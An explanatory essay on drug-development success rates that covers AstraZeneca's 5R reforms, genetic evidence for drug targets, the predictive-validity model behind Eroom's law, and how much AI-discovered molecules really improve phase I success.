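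AstraZeneca responded with the 5R framework, a checklist for judging whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. For our kidney pill, the team would need good evidence that the enzyme causes scarring, that enough of the pill reaches the kidney to block the enzyme, and that a useful dose is not poisonous. They would also have to work out which patients still have enough healthy kidney to benefit, and whether doctors would choose the pill over other treatments. The company added a sixth factor, the right culture, meaning that teams should look for the truth about a project even if that led to closing it.

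From 2005 to 2010, 4% of the company's nominated candidates completed phase III, compared with 19% from 2012 to 2016. These rates start before phase I and stop before regulatory review, so they are not directly comparable with the likelihood of approval. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) gives an industry average of 6% on a similar measure.

PharmaTimes attributes the rise to a sharp fall in the number of molecules under investigation, while the number entering phase III stayed the same. Suppose a company nominates 100 candidates and 4 complete phase III. If it later nominates only 21 and 4 still complete phase III, its success rate rises from 4% to 19%, although the number of successful drugs is the same.

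That could still be an achievement, because dropping candidates at random would have lost future successes along with future failures and left the rate near 4%. To keep the successes, the company needed some idea of which candidates would fail. But it may have kept them partly by preferring easier projects. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objects that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that a better test would be whether the checklist helps with novel biology.

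The size of the effect is very uncertain because there was no control group. AstraZeneca changed its whole research organisation at once, so nobody can know how it would have done without the checklist. A company that reforms after several bad years should expect some recovery anyway, because part of the bad run was probably bad luck. Few drugs nominated in 2012 could have finished phase III by 2016, so many drugs in the later trials must have come from before the reform.

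The industry trend doesn't settle the matter either. *The endless frontier?* finds that attrition had fallen at all stages of development, though the phase III result was not statistically significant, and suggests better target validation as one possible reason. If attrition did fall across the industry, AstraZeneca might have improved somewhat just by keeping up with everyone else. But the Biomedtracker figures in the previous section show the industry's success rate falling, which would make AstraZeneca's rise more impressive.

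Pfizer's figures are another reason for caution. Pfizer calculated in 2015 that only 5% of its drugs entering human trials won approval. It put the rate at 9% through 2019 and 21% through 2020, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate*. Trials take years, so choosing better candidates could hardly have more than doubled the rate in one year. A few results arriving together, or a change in what the company counted, seems a more likely explanation. Pfizer had also narrowed its research from 104 new molecules in ten disease areas at the end of 2010 to 54 in five areas by 2020, according to Scrip's *A Slimmed-Down Pfizer Sets A New R&D Goal*.

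Schuhmacher and colleagues compiled less favorable figures for both companies from public records. Between 2006 and 2022, AstraZeneca won 17 approvals from 129 active ingredients, a rate of 13.2%, and Pfizer's rate was 11.5%. Both are below the 14.3% average for the 18 companies. AstraZeneca's rate covers both bad and good years, so the company could have improved a lot, but the rate does not show that it became unusually good at choosing drugs.

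Judgement probably contributed more at AstraZeneca than in the pharmacokinetic case. The company moved away from rewarding volume, and doubts that teams already had could now stop a project. But it also collected more evidence. *Six decades of evidence*, a paper about why drugs fail in trials, points out that AstraZeneca changed its target validation, pharmacokinetic modelling, biomarkers, choice of patients and safety assessment. The company also introduced new laboratory systems such as organoids, which are miniature tissues grown from human cells. The overall rise cannot show how much each change contributed.

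### Why a genetic variant resembles a trial

Parents have two copies of most genes and pass one to each child at random. Suppose one of a parent's copies carries a variant that makes the enzyme in our kidney example less active. Inheriting that copy is much like being assigned to take a weak version of the drug for life, starting at conception. Children who inherit the other copy serve as the control group.

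Children inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so carriers and non-carriers of the variant should not differ systematically in diet, income or smoking, provided researchers compare people of similar ancestry. If carriers rarely develop kidney scarring, the enzyme is probably a cause of the disease and not a by-product. Researchers call this method Mendelian randomisation.

A well-known example is PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to remove LDL cholesterol from the blood. People with mutations that make PCSK9 overactive have very high cholesterol and coronary artery disease, which suggested that blocking the protein would help. This discovery led to two approved drugs, evolocumab and alirocumab (King, Davis and Degner, 2019, *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*). *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development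 using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier, so this success is a poor guide to what genetics usually achieves.

Genetic variants are an imperfect guide to a drug's effects. A variant acts for life, whereas patients usually start a drug such as pelacarsen after they become ill. Studying a variant also cannot show the side effects of a particular molecule, such as the rise in blood pressure with torcetrapib. And some variants affect several processes in the body, so a benefit may come from a process the drug would not change.

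Genetic evidence for a drug target is strongest when a mutation in a single gene causes the disease. Researchers record such mutations in the OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man) catalogue. Other evidence comes from genome-wide association studies, which scan the DNA of many people for variants that are more common in those with a disease. Most of the variants they find have small effects and lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Such a variant may change the activity of any of several nearby genes, so researchers can easily pick the wrong target.

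### How much genetic support raises success

*Human genetics as a model for target validation* summarises how Nelson and colleagues (2015) used 2013 data to compare drugs with and without genetic support. Genetic evidence supported 2% of drug mechanisms at the preclinical stage but 8.2% of those with approved drugs, and the largest increase came between phases II and III. They estimated that supported mechanisms were about twice as likely to succeed, or 1.8 times as likely when the evidence came from genome-wide studies alone.

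One objection is that a drug's success may have produced the genetic evidence, because scientists pay more attention to a target after a drug works and may be more likely to find and record its link with the disease. King and colleagues at the drug company AbbVie tested this by taking the labels that Nelson's team had assigned in 2013 and checking what had happened to the drugs by 2018. They could follow 5,513 target-disease pairs.

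The results differed greatly between the two kinds of genetic evidence. Pairs with support from OMIM were still significantly more likely to move from phase II to phase III, even when the researchers excluded targets that already had an approved drug for a similar disease. Support from genome-wide studies did not clearly help in any of their separate tests, and it was associated with lower success in moving from phase II to phase III. But when they counted only variants closely tied to a change in the protein, the estimated benefit came close to that of OMIM evidence, which suggests that knowing which gene is responsible matters a great deal.

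Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, repeated the comparison with much more genetic data. They took 29,476 target–disease pairs from a commercial database and counted a pair as supported if the gene for the target had a link to the same disease or a very similar one. For each phase, they calculated:

relative success = (share of supported pairs that advance) ÷ (share of unsupported pairs that advance)

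Multiplying the ratios for the separate phases gives a ratio for the whole path from phase I to the market, which was 2.6 for all genetic evidence and 3.7 for single-gene evidence from OMIM. In most disease areas, the advantage was largest in phases II and III, when companies test efficacy, and smallest in phase I. One would expect this pattern if genetics helps companies avoid wrong mechanisms.

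Most drugs with genetic support still fail, even if they are 2.6 times as likely to reach the market. If 6 in 100 unsupported programmes reached the market, about 16 in 100 supported ones would. The saving for a company is also fairly modest. King and colleagues quote an estimate that raising the share of drugs with genetic support from 15% to 50% would cut the direct research cost of each launched drug by 22%, plus or minus 13 percentage points.

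Diseases with clear genetic causes may be easier to diagnose and to test drugs in, and this, rather than better targets, could explain part of the advantage. Minikel and colleagues checked one version of this explanation and found that higher success rates for rare-disease drugs did not account for the OMIM result. They also looked at drugs that companies had tried in several diseases, adjusting for the furthest stage each drug reached in any of them. The odds of reaching a later stage were 82% higher for diseases with genetic support. This is strong evidence that the advantage does not come only from some companies making better molecules.

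Their way of counting may also have exaggerated the difference. They recorded the furthest phase that each target–disease pair had reached, so a target pursued by ten companies had ten chances to succeed. If companies crowd into the most studied targets, and geneticists also know most about those targets, the extra attempts could explain some of the difference. However, they also ignored whether a variant made a gene more or less active, so they counted some drugs as supported that pushed the target the wrong way. This would tend to hide part of the true benefit.

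Most of the genetic support in the study was discovered only after the drug programme had begun. The biology is just as real, but a company choosing its targets at the time could not have used this evidence. The test by King and colleagues is the best available answer to this problem, and its results clearly support only single-gene evidence.

Later work mostly supports the view that the quality of the evidence matters. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* found that targets with variants likely to damage the protein were 2.84 times as likely to reach approval. The ratio was 1.57 for targets supported only by statistical links between a variant and molecular measurements such as gene activity.

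A 2026 review, *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, reports that about 60% of drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had genetic support. Nelson's team found a much lower share, 8.2%, presumably because the two analyses define drugs and support differently. The 60% figure also can't be used to judge success rates without knowing the share of failed drugs that had genetic support.

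### When better selection works

Companies have left much of the genetic evidence unused. Minikel and colleagues found that only 4.8% of the target–disease pairs in active trials had genetic support, barely more than the 4.2% among pairs that companies had abandoned. They also found that companies had run human trials of drugs against 1,147 targets with a genetic link to at least one disease, but had tested only 373 of those targets (33%) in a disease with such a link.

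This is some of the best evidence that a better reasoner could reduce failure now, with no new trials. If companies redirected existing drugs to the diseases for which they have genetic support, more of the drugs should succeed. Poor reasoning doesn't explain all of the neglect, though. Most of the genetic findings are recent, and on average 13 years have passed between a genetic discovery and the first trial of a drug that uses it. Some supported targets need a drug that increases their activity, which is often harder to make than one that blocks them. Others may cause diseases with too few patients to interest a company.

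Genetic evidence is also much better for ranking drugs already in trials than for producing new ones. In type 2 diabetes, marketed drugs target 4 of the 19 genes with single-gene evidence, 1 of the 217 genes known only from genome-wide studies before 2020, and 2 of the 645 genes found since then. Finding the few good targets among those 862 genes would still take experiments, or much better reasoning than anyone has yet managed.

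The genetic evidence came from large-scale measurement. One of the databases that Minikel and colleagues used draws on 394,841 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. None of them had to take an experimental drug, so once the data existed, a company could use it to choose a target without running another trial. AstraZeneca's managers likewise could tell promising projects from the rest only if the evidence behind them differed. A better selector can make better use of such differences, and may notice ones that people have missed, but it cannot choose well among projects if nobody has made informative observations about them.

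Where such observations are missing, a careful company can still lower its failure rate by not trying to develop a drug. But stricter selection could rule out some lucky discoveries. PharmaTimes cites a 2012 paper which found that 24% of drugs then on the market, and 35% of cancer drugs, were discovered wholly or partly by luck. Stricter selection also doesn't help patients whose disease has no well-supported target, because the company improves its success rate only by no longer working on their disease.

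## Why does a better test matter more than more candidates?

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall overall. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year while spending grew. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors named the trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the exponential improvement of computer chips.

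The decline is puzzling because researchers' tools improved over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes examples from the 2012 paper. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. If drug discovery depended mainly on searching through enough molecules, these gains should have made new drugs much cheaper.

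The 2012 paper gave four causes, which Scannell repeated in his interview with Lubroth. He calls one the "better than the Beatles" problem, meaning that a new drug has to compete with all the successful old ones, most of which are now cheap generics. Regulators also became more cautious after each drug scandal, and companies got used to adding money and staff to solve problems. Finally, companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would raise the chance that a drug works in people. Scannell still thinks the list is broadly right for 1950 to 2010.

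Only the last of these causes is about predicting what a drug will do. Spending per drug can rise even if predictions stay equally good, so Eroom's law alone is weak evidence that biology is hard to predict.

The decline stopped around 2010, but it is not clear that productivity has recovered. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per dollar has been roughly flat since then. Scannell's earlier OECD essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, described a modest rise, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases, so each new drug had fewer eligible patients. Another OECD essay, Szalay's *AI in drug discovery*, says the cost per approval had largely stabilised by the end of the 2010s.

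The figures are less encouraging for the large companies that the accountancy firm Deloitte follows. Their average cost of taking a late-stage drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*. Their expected return on research was 7.0% in 2025, but only 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes.

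Companies have had plenty of drugs to test. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 22,940 at the start of 2026.

### The selection model

Scannell and Bosley treat drug discovery as a series of choices that people make using imperfect tests. Suppose a company has N compounds that might treat our kidney disease. Each compound's true value is how much it would help patients, which nobody can observe in advance. The company tests every compound, for example in mice with damaged kidneys, and picks the one with the highest score. The test's predictive validity is the correlation, r, between the scores and the true values. The scores are useless if r is 0 and rank the compounds perfectly if r is 1.

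In the simplest version, scores and true values both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and we measure both in standard deviations above the average compound. The relationship between them is then:

true value = r × score + error

The error averages zero whatever the score, so the expected true value of the company's pick is:

expected true value = r × expected highest score among N compounds

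The expected highest score rises slowly with N because very high scores are very rare. It is about 2.51 for 100 compounds, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. Multiplying these by r gives the expected true value of the pick:

| Compounds tested | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 3.40 |

A company that screens 10,000 compounds using a test with r = 0.3 can expect a pick worth 0.3 × 3.85 = 1.16. A rival that screens 100 compounds using a test with r = 0.5 can expect 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25, which is slightly better. The first company would have to screen about 40,000 compounds to catch up without improving its test.

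A top score reflects both the compound's merit and the test's errors. A compound might score well in mice, for example, because it suits mouse kidneys. The more compounds a company screens with a poor test, the more of these misleadingly high scores it has to choose from.

A company needs a drug good enough for approval, though, so expected value is not quite the right measure. If only one compound in 1,000 is that good, both companies' picks have about a 2% chance of success, and the second company's small lead disappears. Its better test then only makes up for searching a hundredth as many compounds.

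A better test helps much more if the company can use it on many compounds. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, assume that one compound in 1,000 is good enough. On that assumption, with 10,000 compounds, raising the test's predictive validity (r) from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the chance that the chosen compound will work from 5% to 10%. A company that kept r at 0.4 would need to test about 40 times as many compounds to get the same improvement.

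### What the full model adds

Scannell and Bosley's own model used a pass mark instead of picking the top scorer, and they calculated what share of the compounds that passed were truly good. They tried cases where one compound in 100 was good and cases where one in 100,000 was. Across much of the range, raising r by 0.1 increased that share more than testing ten times as many compounds, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested. Testing more compounds helped a lot when r was high and good compounds were very rare, but hardly at all when r was very low.

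Most biologists would regard a difference of 0.1 in a correlation as small, and they could rarely detect it. Scannell and colleagues say it takes hundreds of compounds to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. Yet they estimate that a difference of 0.1, applied to all the work before phase I, could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug entering human trials.

Companies usually run several tests in a row, so Scannell and Bosley also modelled sequences. In one example, a tenth of the compounds are good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test at r = 0.9, a company screens 14 compounds for each good one it finds. It screens 33 with two tests at 0.7 and 70 with three at 0.6, and in both cases a larger share of the compounds that pass are bad than with the single test. Extra tests are most useful when they make different mistakes. A second test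 can make the choice worse if its results mostly repeat the first test's and poorly predict how patients respond.

Scannell and Bosley think a decline in the quality of tests may explain much of Eroom's law. When a disease has a good test, researchers use it to find good drugs, the patents expire, and the drugs become cheap generics. Companies then have little reason to work on that disease, so they stop using the test. Diseases with poor tests remain without good treatments, and researchers keep using those tests because they have nothing better. The average test in use would therefore get worse over time. Companies may have added to the decline by replacing tests in whole animals with faster ones on single proteins.

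The model shows that a small fall in r could cancel out large gains in speed, but it doesn't show that r fell. Nobody measured the average predictive validity of the industry's tests in 1950 or 2010. The success of drugs for rare genetic diseases since 2010 fits the explanation, because researchers can often build good tests when one known gene causes the disease. But the other causes in the 2012 paper could also account for much of the decline.

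### Tests that track patients well or badly

Antibiotics are an example of a small search beating a large one. In the early 1930s the German researcher Gerhard Domagk tested dyes, probably no more than several hundred, in bacterial cultures and infected mice. One dye did nothing to bacteria in culture but protected the mice, because the body converts it into its active form. His team improved it to produce Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial of its kind.

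By 1995 the industry had switched to screening compounds against single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such campaigns with up to 500,000 compounds each and found no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. One likely reason is that many compounds that bind to an isolated protein cannot get into a live bacterium, or the bacterium pumps them out. Scannell and colleagues use assumed correlations to illustrate the effect of a better test, comparing the best of 200 compounds at r = 0.8 with the best of 10 million at r = 0.2. In the simple formula, the expected values are about 2.2 and 1.1.

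The comparison is partly unfair because GlaxoSmithKline wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, and its chemical libraries may have been poorly suited to the task. Scannell and colleagues reply that companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s with tests much like Domagk's. But those antibiotics may have been the easier ones to find.

The development of hepatitis C drugs relied on a new test. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to test drugs against it. About ten years later, after many false leads, Lohmann and colleagues created "replicons", shortened viral genomes that copy themselves inside cultured cells. A replicon lacks the parts needed to build a complete virus, but it has the copying machinery that the drugs needed to block. Replicons gave companies both a better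 test and a way to screen large numbers of compounds, and companies relied on them to develop drugs that now cure most patients quickly.

Alzheimer's disease is close to the opposite extreme. Mice do not normally get it, partly because their version of amyloid-β, the protein that clumps in patients' brains, differs from ours at three points. Researchers have made more than 100 kinds of genetically altered mice to imitate the disease. The two most widely used reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes that occur in patients, according to a 2025 study that Deep Phenotype cites. Further genetic changes, including some that affect the protein tau, raise this to about 42%.

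These percentages don't measure predictive validity. The hepatitis C replicon leaves out much of the virus but still works as a test because it includes the part that matters for the drugs. But nobody knows which of the changes missing from these mice matter in Alzheimer's, so a drug's success in the mice is weak evidence that it will help patients.

For stroke, the gap between animals and people is easier to explain. Scannell and colleagues quote a 2007 review that found at least 883 drugs with some evidence of benefit in animals. Researchers had tested 97 of them in people, and only two, aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, clearly worked. In 19 published studies of another drug, tirilazad, animals received it a median of 10 minutes after the stroke, while the median delay in the failed human trials was five hours. Someone could have noticed this difference by comparing the studies,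 without a new experiment, but might not have known how much it mattered.

Cancer researchers also had useful information they did not apply. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute screened drugs on two lines of fast-growing mouse leukaemia cells. Drugs developed with tests like these cured some rare, fast-growing cancers, including childhood leukaemias, but did little for most patients with advanced disease. Doctors had known since the 1960s that a tumour's growth rate affects how well it responds to such drugs.

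Some animal tests are good, and Scannell and colleagues give the example of a strain of rat with naturally high blood pressure, used to test drugs for that condition. But the record across medicine is poor. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a 2023 review, cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over into randomised human trials.

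### Assumptions and limits

The exact numbers depend on the normal distribution, but Scannell and Bosley usually got similar results when they repeated their analysis with other distributions. They also assumed that good compounds are rare, at most about one in ten, so the model fits the work before human trials better than the trials themselves, where a larger share of the drugs may be good.

A more serious problem is that the simple formula treats the N compounds as independent draws. Suppose a company tests a million molecules that all block the same kidney enzyme. If the enzyme is the wrong target, every one of them will fail, so the company has in effect made only one attempt. The industry's pipeline has a similar weakness, since about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets, according to an estimate cited in Deep Phenotype.

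The model also treats the starting pool as fixed, whereas chemists learn from each round of tests and make new molecules. The pool matters because even a perfect test is no use if nothing in it works. A very good designer might start with a much better pool, and then even a mediocre test would produce more successes.

A single value of r can also mislead, because a test's accuracy can vary with the disease and the compound. A mouse test might rank blood-pressure drugs well and stroke drugs badly, or work for an early stage of a disease but not a late one. It may also fail for unusual compounds, and the top scorers in a very large search are often unusual.

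Researchers can rarely measure r, and this is the hardest limit to get around. To do so, they would need to give patients a representative sample of compounds, including those that failed in animals, which would be unethical and far too expensive. Scannell and colleagues suggest running drugs with known effects through a test to see whether it ranks them correctly, but this works only for diseases where companies have already tried many drugs. Estimates for new diseases remain educated guesses. Because r is so rarely measured, the theory is hard to refute: after any failure, one can say that r must have been low.

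### Would a smarter designer raise N or r?

Computers have raised N. According to Szalay, a laboratory can screen about a million molecules, while companies can screen between a billion and 10<sup>15</sup> by computer. In the simple formula, going from a million to 10<sup>15</sup> raises the expected highest score from 4.86 to about 8.0. If r is 0.3, this helps as much as raising r to 0.49 in a search of a million, so a large enough increase in N could matter a great deal.

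But this assumes that the computer's score predicts benefit to patients as well as the laboratory test does. A typical virtual screen predicts only whether a molecule will bind to its target, and binding is just one of the things a drug has to do. Shaywitz (2026) points out in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases already contain more than a million molecules known to act on a biological target, while only thousands of drugs are on the market.

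A smarter designer might also raise r by making better use of existing evidence. Scannell and colleagues count a committee's decision as a kind of test, and say that careless or biased committees predict much less well than their information allows. The evidence limits how high r can be, and companies often fall short of that limit, as in the tirilazad studies and the research on tumour growth. Scannell and colleagues also cite a review of 28 brochures that summarise the evidence on drugs entering phase I for the doctors running the trials. Fewer than a third included any reason for choosing the animal model, and none compared it with the alternatives.

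A lack of intelligence only partly explains this. Scannell told Lubroth that the industry scientists he met generally knew far more than he did about their models' weaknesses, but had to ignore this knowledge at work. If they admit that a model is bad, managers may cancel their programme. An AI might give a franker assessment, but that would raise r only if managers acted on it.

Raising the ceiling itself takes new evidence or a better test. Training an AI on results from poor tests, Scannell says, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". A smarter scientist might have thought of the hepatitis C replicon sooner, but would still have had to find versions of the viral genome and cell lines that worked together. Companies also have little incentive to pay for such work, because once early trials reveal which target a new test has identified, rivals can make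 their own drugs against it.

Companies can also raise r by choosing their problems carefully. Drug Target Review gives the example of Vertex and Regeneron, which favour diseases with very strong human genetic evidence. But a designer who has to solve one particular problem cannot do this.

The most direct way to test whether an AI raises r would be a forecasting contest. Researchers could give an AI and a group of human experts the same files on several hundred drugs about to enter phase II, have both rank the drugs, and wait for the trial results. If the AI's ranking were clearly better, it would have raised r without any new data. Scannell and colleagues propose a quicker version, in which researchers develop a method on one set of old projects and check it on another. An AI would have to be checked on results more recent than its training data, which might otherwise contain them.

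Trial success rates are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. If AI raises only the number of candidates (N), more drugs should enter trials, and sooner, but phase II success rates should improve little. If it raises how well tests predict efficacy (r), AI-developed drugs should succeed in phase II more often than conventional drugs with similar targets and diseases.

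## Do AI-discovered molecules pass phase I more often?

AI-discovered drugs seem to pass phase I more often than other drugs, though the gap is probably smaller than in the most quoted figures. Those figures come from one small count by Jayatunga and colleagues, published in Drug Discovery Today in 2024. They judged 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase I to be successful, or 87.5%. The industry's usual success rate is about 40% to 65%.

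The count came from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. In BCG's notice of it, *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Meier, Markey and van Langen call it a first analysis of "AI-native" biotech companies, meaning firms built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that the researchers searched the pipelines of more than 100 such companies and found 75 molecules that had entered human trials since 2015. The molecules included small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines discovered with AI, drugs against targets that AI had identified, and existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease. About half of the trials were in cancer.

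The number of these molecules in trials was growing by more than 60% a year, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary of the study. Most of the 75 were therefore recent, which is why only 24 had completed phase I by December 2023.

With only 24 results, the true success rate could be well below or above 87.5%. A standard 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 69% to 96%. The bottom of that range is slightly above the top of the historical range. If AI-discovered molecules really passed 52% of the time, the industry's rate for 2011–2020, at least 21 of 24 would pass in about one sample in 3,500. If the true rate were 65%, that would happen in about one sample in 75.

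Luck is therefore a poor explanation. But the calculation assumes that the 24 molecules are a fair sample of AI-discovered drugs and BCG judged them by the same standard as the comparison drugs.

The standard matters because a drug can complete phase I safely and go no further. One example is DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that entered trials in 2020. It had a favourable safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, but its developer dropped it after phase I. In the industry figures, a programme passes phase I only if it moves on to phase II. *Clinical Potential* describes the 21 molecules as having completed phase I and been "deemed successful", which could be a looser test. With only 24 molecules, reclassifying two successes as failures would lower the rate from 87.5% to 79%.

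### Later evidence

The data company PitchBook also reports that AI-native companies pass phase I 80% to 90% of the time, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook's range for the industry, 40% to 65%, and its count of ten completed phase II trials match BCG's figures. PitchBook was probably using the same data, so its report adds little evidence to BCG's.

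*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* (Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for the annual meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, gives a larger count. It identified 117 AI-enabled drugs at 63 companies, according to the consultancy page IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). By December 2025, 60 of the drugs (51%) had completed phase I. The 51% includes every drug that finished the trial, whatever the result, so it isn't a success rate. If someone recorded the results for all 60 and the success rate stayed near 87%, the 95% interval would narrow from about 27 percentage points to about 17.

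The best comparison so far comes from the IQVIA Institute, which compared AI-enabled programmes at "emerging" companies with programmes that did not use AI at companies of the same type and size. An emerging company spends an estimated $200 million or less a year on research, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025*. Roland (2026), *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that the AI-enabled programmes passed phase I 75% of the time over the latest three-year period.

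This comparison is fairer than BCG's because both groups of programmes come from small companies, and because IQVIA verified each programme's use of AI instead of relying on companies' own labels. Roland calls the difference a "substantial advantage", but he doesn't give the comparison group's success rate or the number of programmes, and he says the AI group was relatively small. A 75% success rate would have a 95% interval of 60% to 86% if the AI group had 40 programmes, or 53% to 89% if it had 20.

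The size of the advantage is also unknown without the comparison group's rate. In Chancellor's data, fewer than 40% of all programmes passed phase I in 2021–23, so 75% could be about twice the normal rate. But small companies may differ from the industry as a whole, and IQVIA may define success differently in its database.

Across the whole industry, about 75% of drug candidates passed phase I in 2006–08, before companies used the phase so often to look for early signs of benefit. A company that still used it only to check safety and dose might pass about as many without AI. The phase I success rate therefore depends on how strictly a company judges its candidates as well as on how good its molecules are.

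### Explanations other than better design

One possible explanation is that AI companies choose familiar targets. Roland reports that the largest group of programmes in IQVIA's analysis used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew. Suppose three earlier drugs have blocked the enzyme in our kidney example without harming anyone. A fourth drug could still be toxic, but blocking the enzyme is unlikely to be the cause. If the fourth drug passed phase I, some of the credit would belong to the people who tested the first three. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of target choice, researchers would need to compare AI-discovered drugs with conventional drugs against the same targets. Neither BCG's count nor IQVIA's comparison does this.

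PitchBook suggests that better choice of targets may explain the high phase I success rate. This could be true if AI helps companies avoid targets that are dangerous to block. But the choice of target affects a drug's chances mainly by determining whether the drug can improve the disease, and most phase I trials are not designed to test that. If better targets were the main reason, the advantage should be larger in phase II than in phase I.

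Repurposed drugs probably raised BCG's figure. An existing drug has usually been through safety tests in people, so it is much more likely to pass another one. Repurposed drugs dominated the AI pipeline before 2020, though they made up only about 15% of it by 2023, and the older programmes are the most likely to have finished phase I. If 12 of the 24 molecules were repurposed and all 12 passed, 9 of the other 12 would have passed, or 75%. The interval around that figure runs from 47% to 91%, which includes the industry average.

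Unreported failures could also have inflated the success rate. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a substantial share of BCG's data on outcomes came from companies' own announcements. Companies like to announce good results, but they may remove a failed drug from their websites without announcing the failure. BCG's analysis left out 51 of the 75 molecules because they had not completed phase I. If 8 of these had failed without an announcement, the success rate would be 21 out of 32, or 66%. The rate would fall to the industry's 52% only if 16 had failed unannounced, which seems unlikely.

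But several smaller biases could together have the same effect. Suppose that 6 of the 24 molecules were repurposed drugs that all passed, and that 4 molecules outside the 24 failed without an announcement. The success rate among new molecules would then be 15 out of 22, or 68%, with an interval from 47% to 84%. Nobody has published evidence for these numbers, but fairly ordinary flaws in the data could make BCG's result compatible with no advantage.

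Trials still under way could bias the result in either direction. A drug that makes volunteers ill may fail within weeks, while a successful trial runs for its full length, so failures would be over-represented among the early results of a fast-growing pipeline. But a company undecided about a disappointing drug may leave it listed as active for years.

Young companies also have a reason to keep testing a drug that looks mediocre. A large company with 50 drugs in trials can drop one, but a company with a single drug may have to close if it does the same. For an AI company, the drug also advertises its technology. AstraZeneca's teams had a similar incentive before the company's reforms, and many of their drugs passed phase I but failed in phase II.

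IQVIA's comparison deals with much of this problem, because small companies without AI are under similar pressure. Roland also points out that if AI companies were just pushing weak drugs through phase I, they should have a lower phase II success rate than their peers. IQVIA found that the rates were about the same. This is fairly good evidence against the explanation, though a comparison of so few programmes could easily miss a moderate difference.

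The comparison with the rest of the industry has other problems, not all of which favour AI. BCG counted molecules, whereas the industry's 52% counts each pairing of a drug with a disease. Counting pairings tends to give a lower success rate, so this difference would make the AI molecules look better than they are.

The mix of diseases probably makes AI-discovered molecules look worse, because about half of them were for cancer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) cites a phase I failure rate of 64.7% for cancer programmes in 2017–2025, so only 35.3% passed. If ordinary cancer drugs pass so rarely, a fair comparison group for the AI-discovered molecules might have a success rate near the lower end of the historical range.

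The AI label is another source of doubt. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework* notes that companies apply it both to drugs for which AI helped find a promising starting molecule and to drugs for which AI drove the whole process. Companies can also change how much credit they give the AI once they know the result. IntuitionLabs reports that after DSP-1181 failed, the head of Exscientia, the AI company that designed it, said his company had only designed the molecule and its partner had made the clinical decisions. He may well have been right, but companies have less reason to separate the two roles when a drug succeeds.

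BCG and IQVIA also have a commercial interest in the subject. BCG advises drug companies, and IQVIA sells them services from development planning to running trials, so both benefit if their clients are optimistic about new methods. That doesn't suggest either of them made up a result, and both published findings unflattering to AI, such as ordinary phase II success rates. But it does give readers a reason to want the list of programmes, so they can check which drugs each firm included and how it judged them.

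AI-discovered molecules probably have an advantage in phase I. Two analyses with different methods both found one, and the bias from company size, which might have explained BCG's result, should be much smaller in IQVIA's. The size of the advantage is much less certain. IQVIA's 75% is a better guide than BCG's 87.5%, but even that may be due in large part to familiar targets.

### What passing phase I shows

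AI could plausibly help molecules pass phase I. Chemists have tested huge numbers of compounds to find out how well they dissolve, how quickly liver enzymes break them down and whether they poison cells. A machine-learning model can learn from those results which features of a molecule tend to cause problems. For our kidney pill, the chemists could use the model to score thousands of possible versions before making any, and keep those predicted to block the target enzyme without being broken down too quickly by the liver or harming the heart.

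If the best version passes a phase I trial in 60 healthy volunteers, the company knows that people can take the pill for a short time at a dose that might be useful. Many candidates never get that far.

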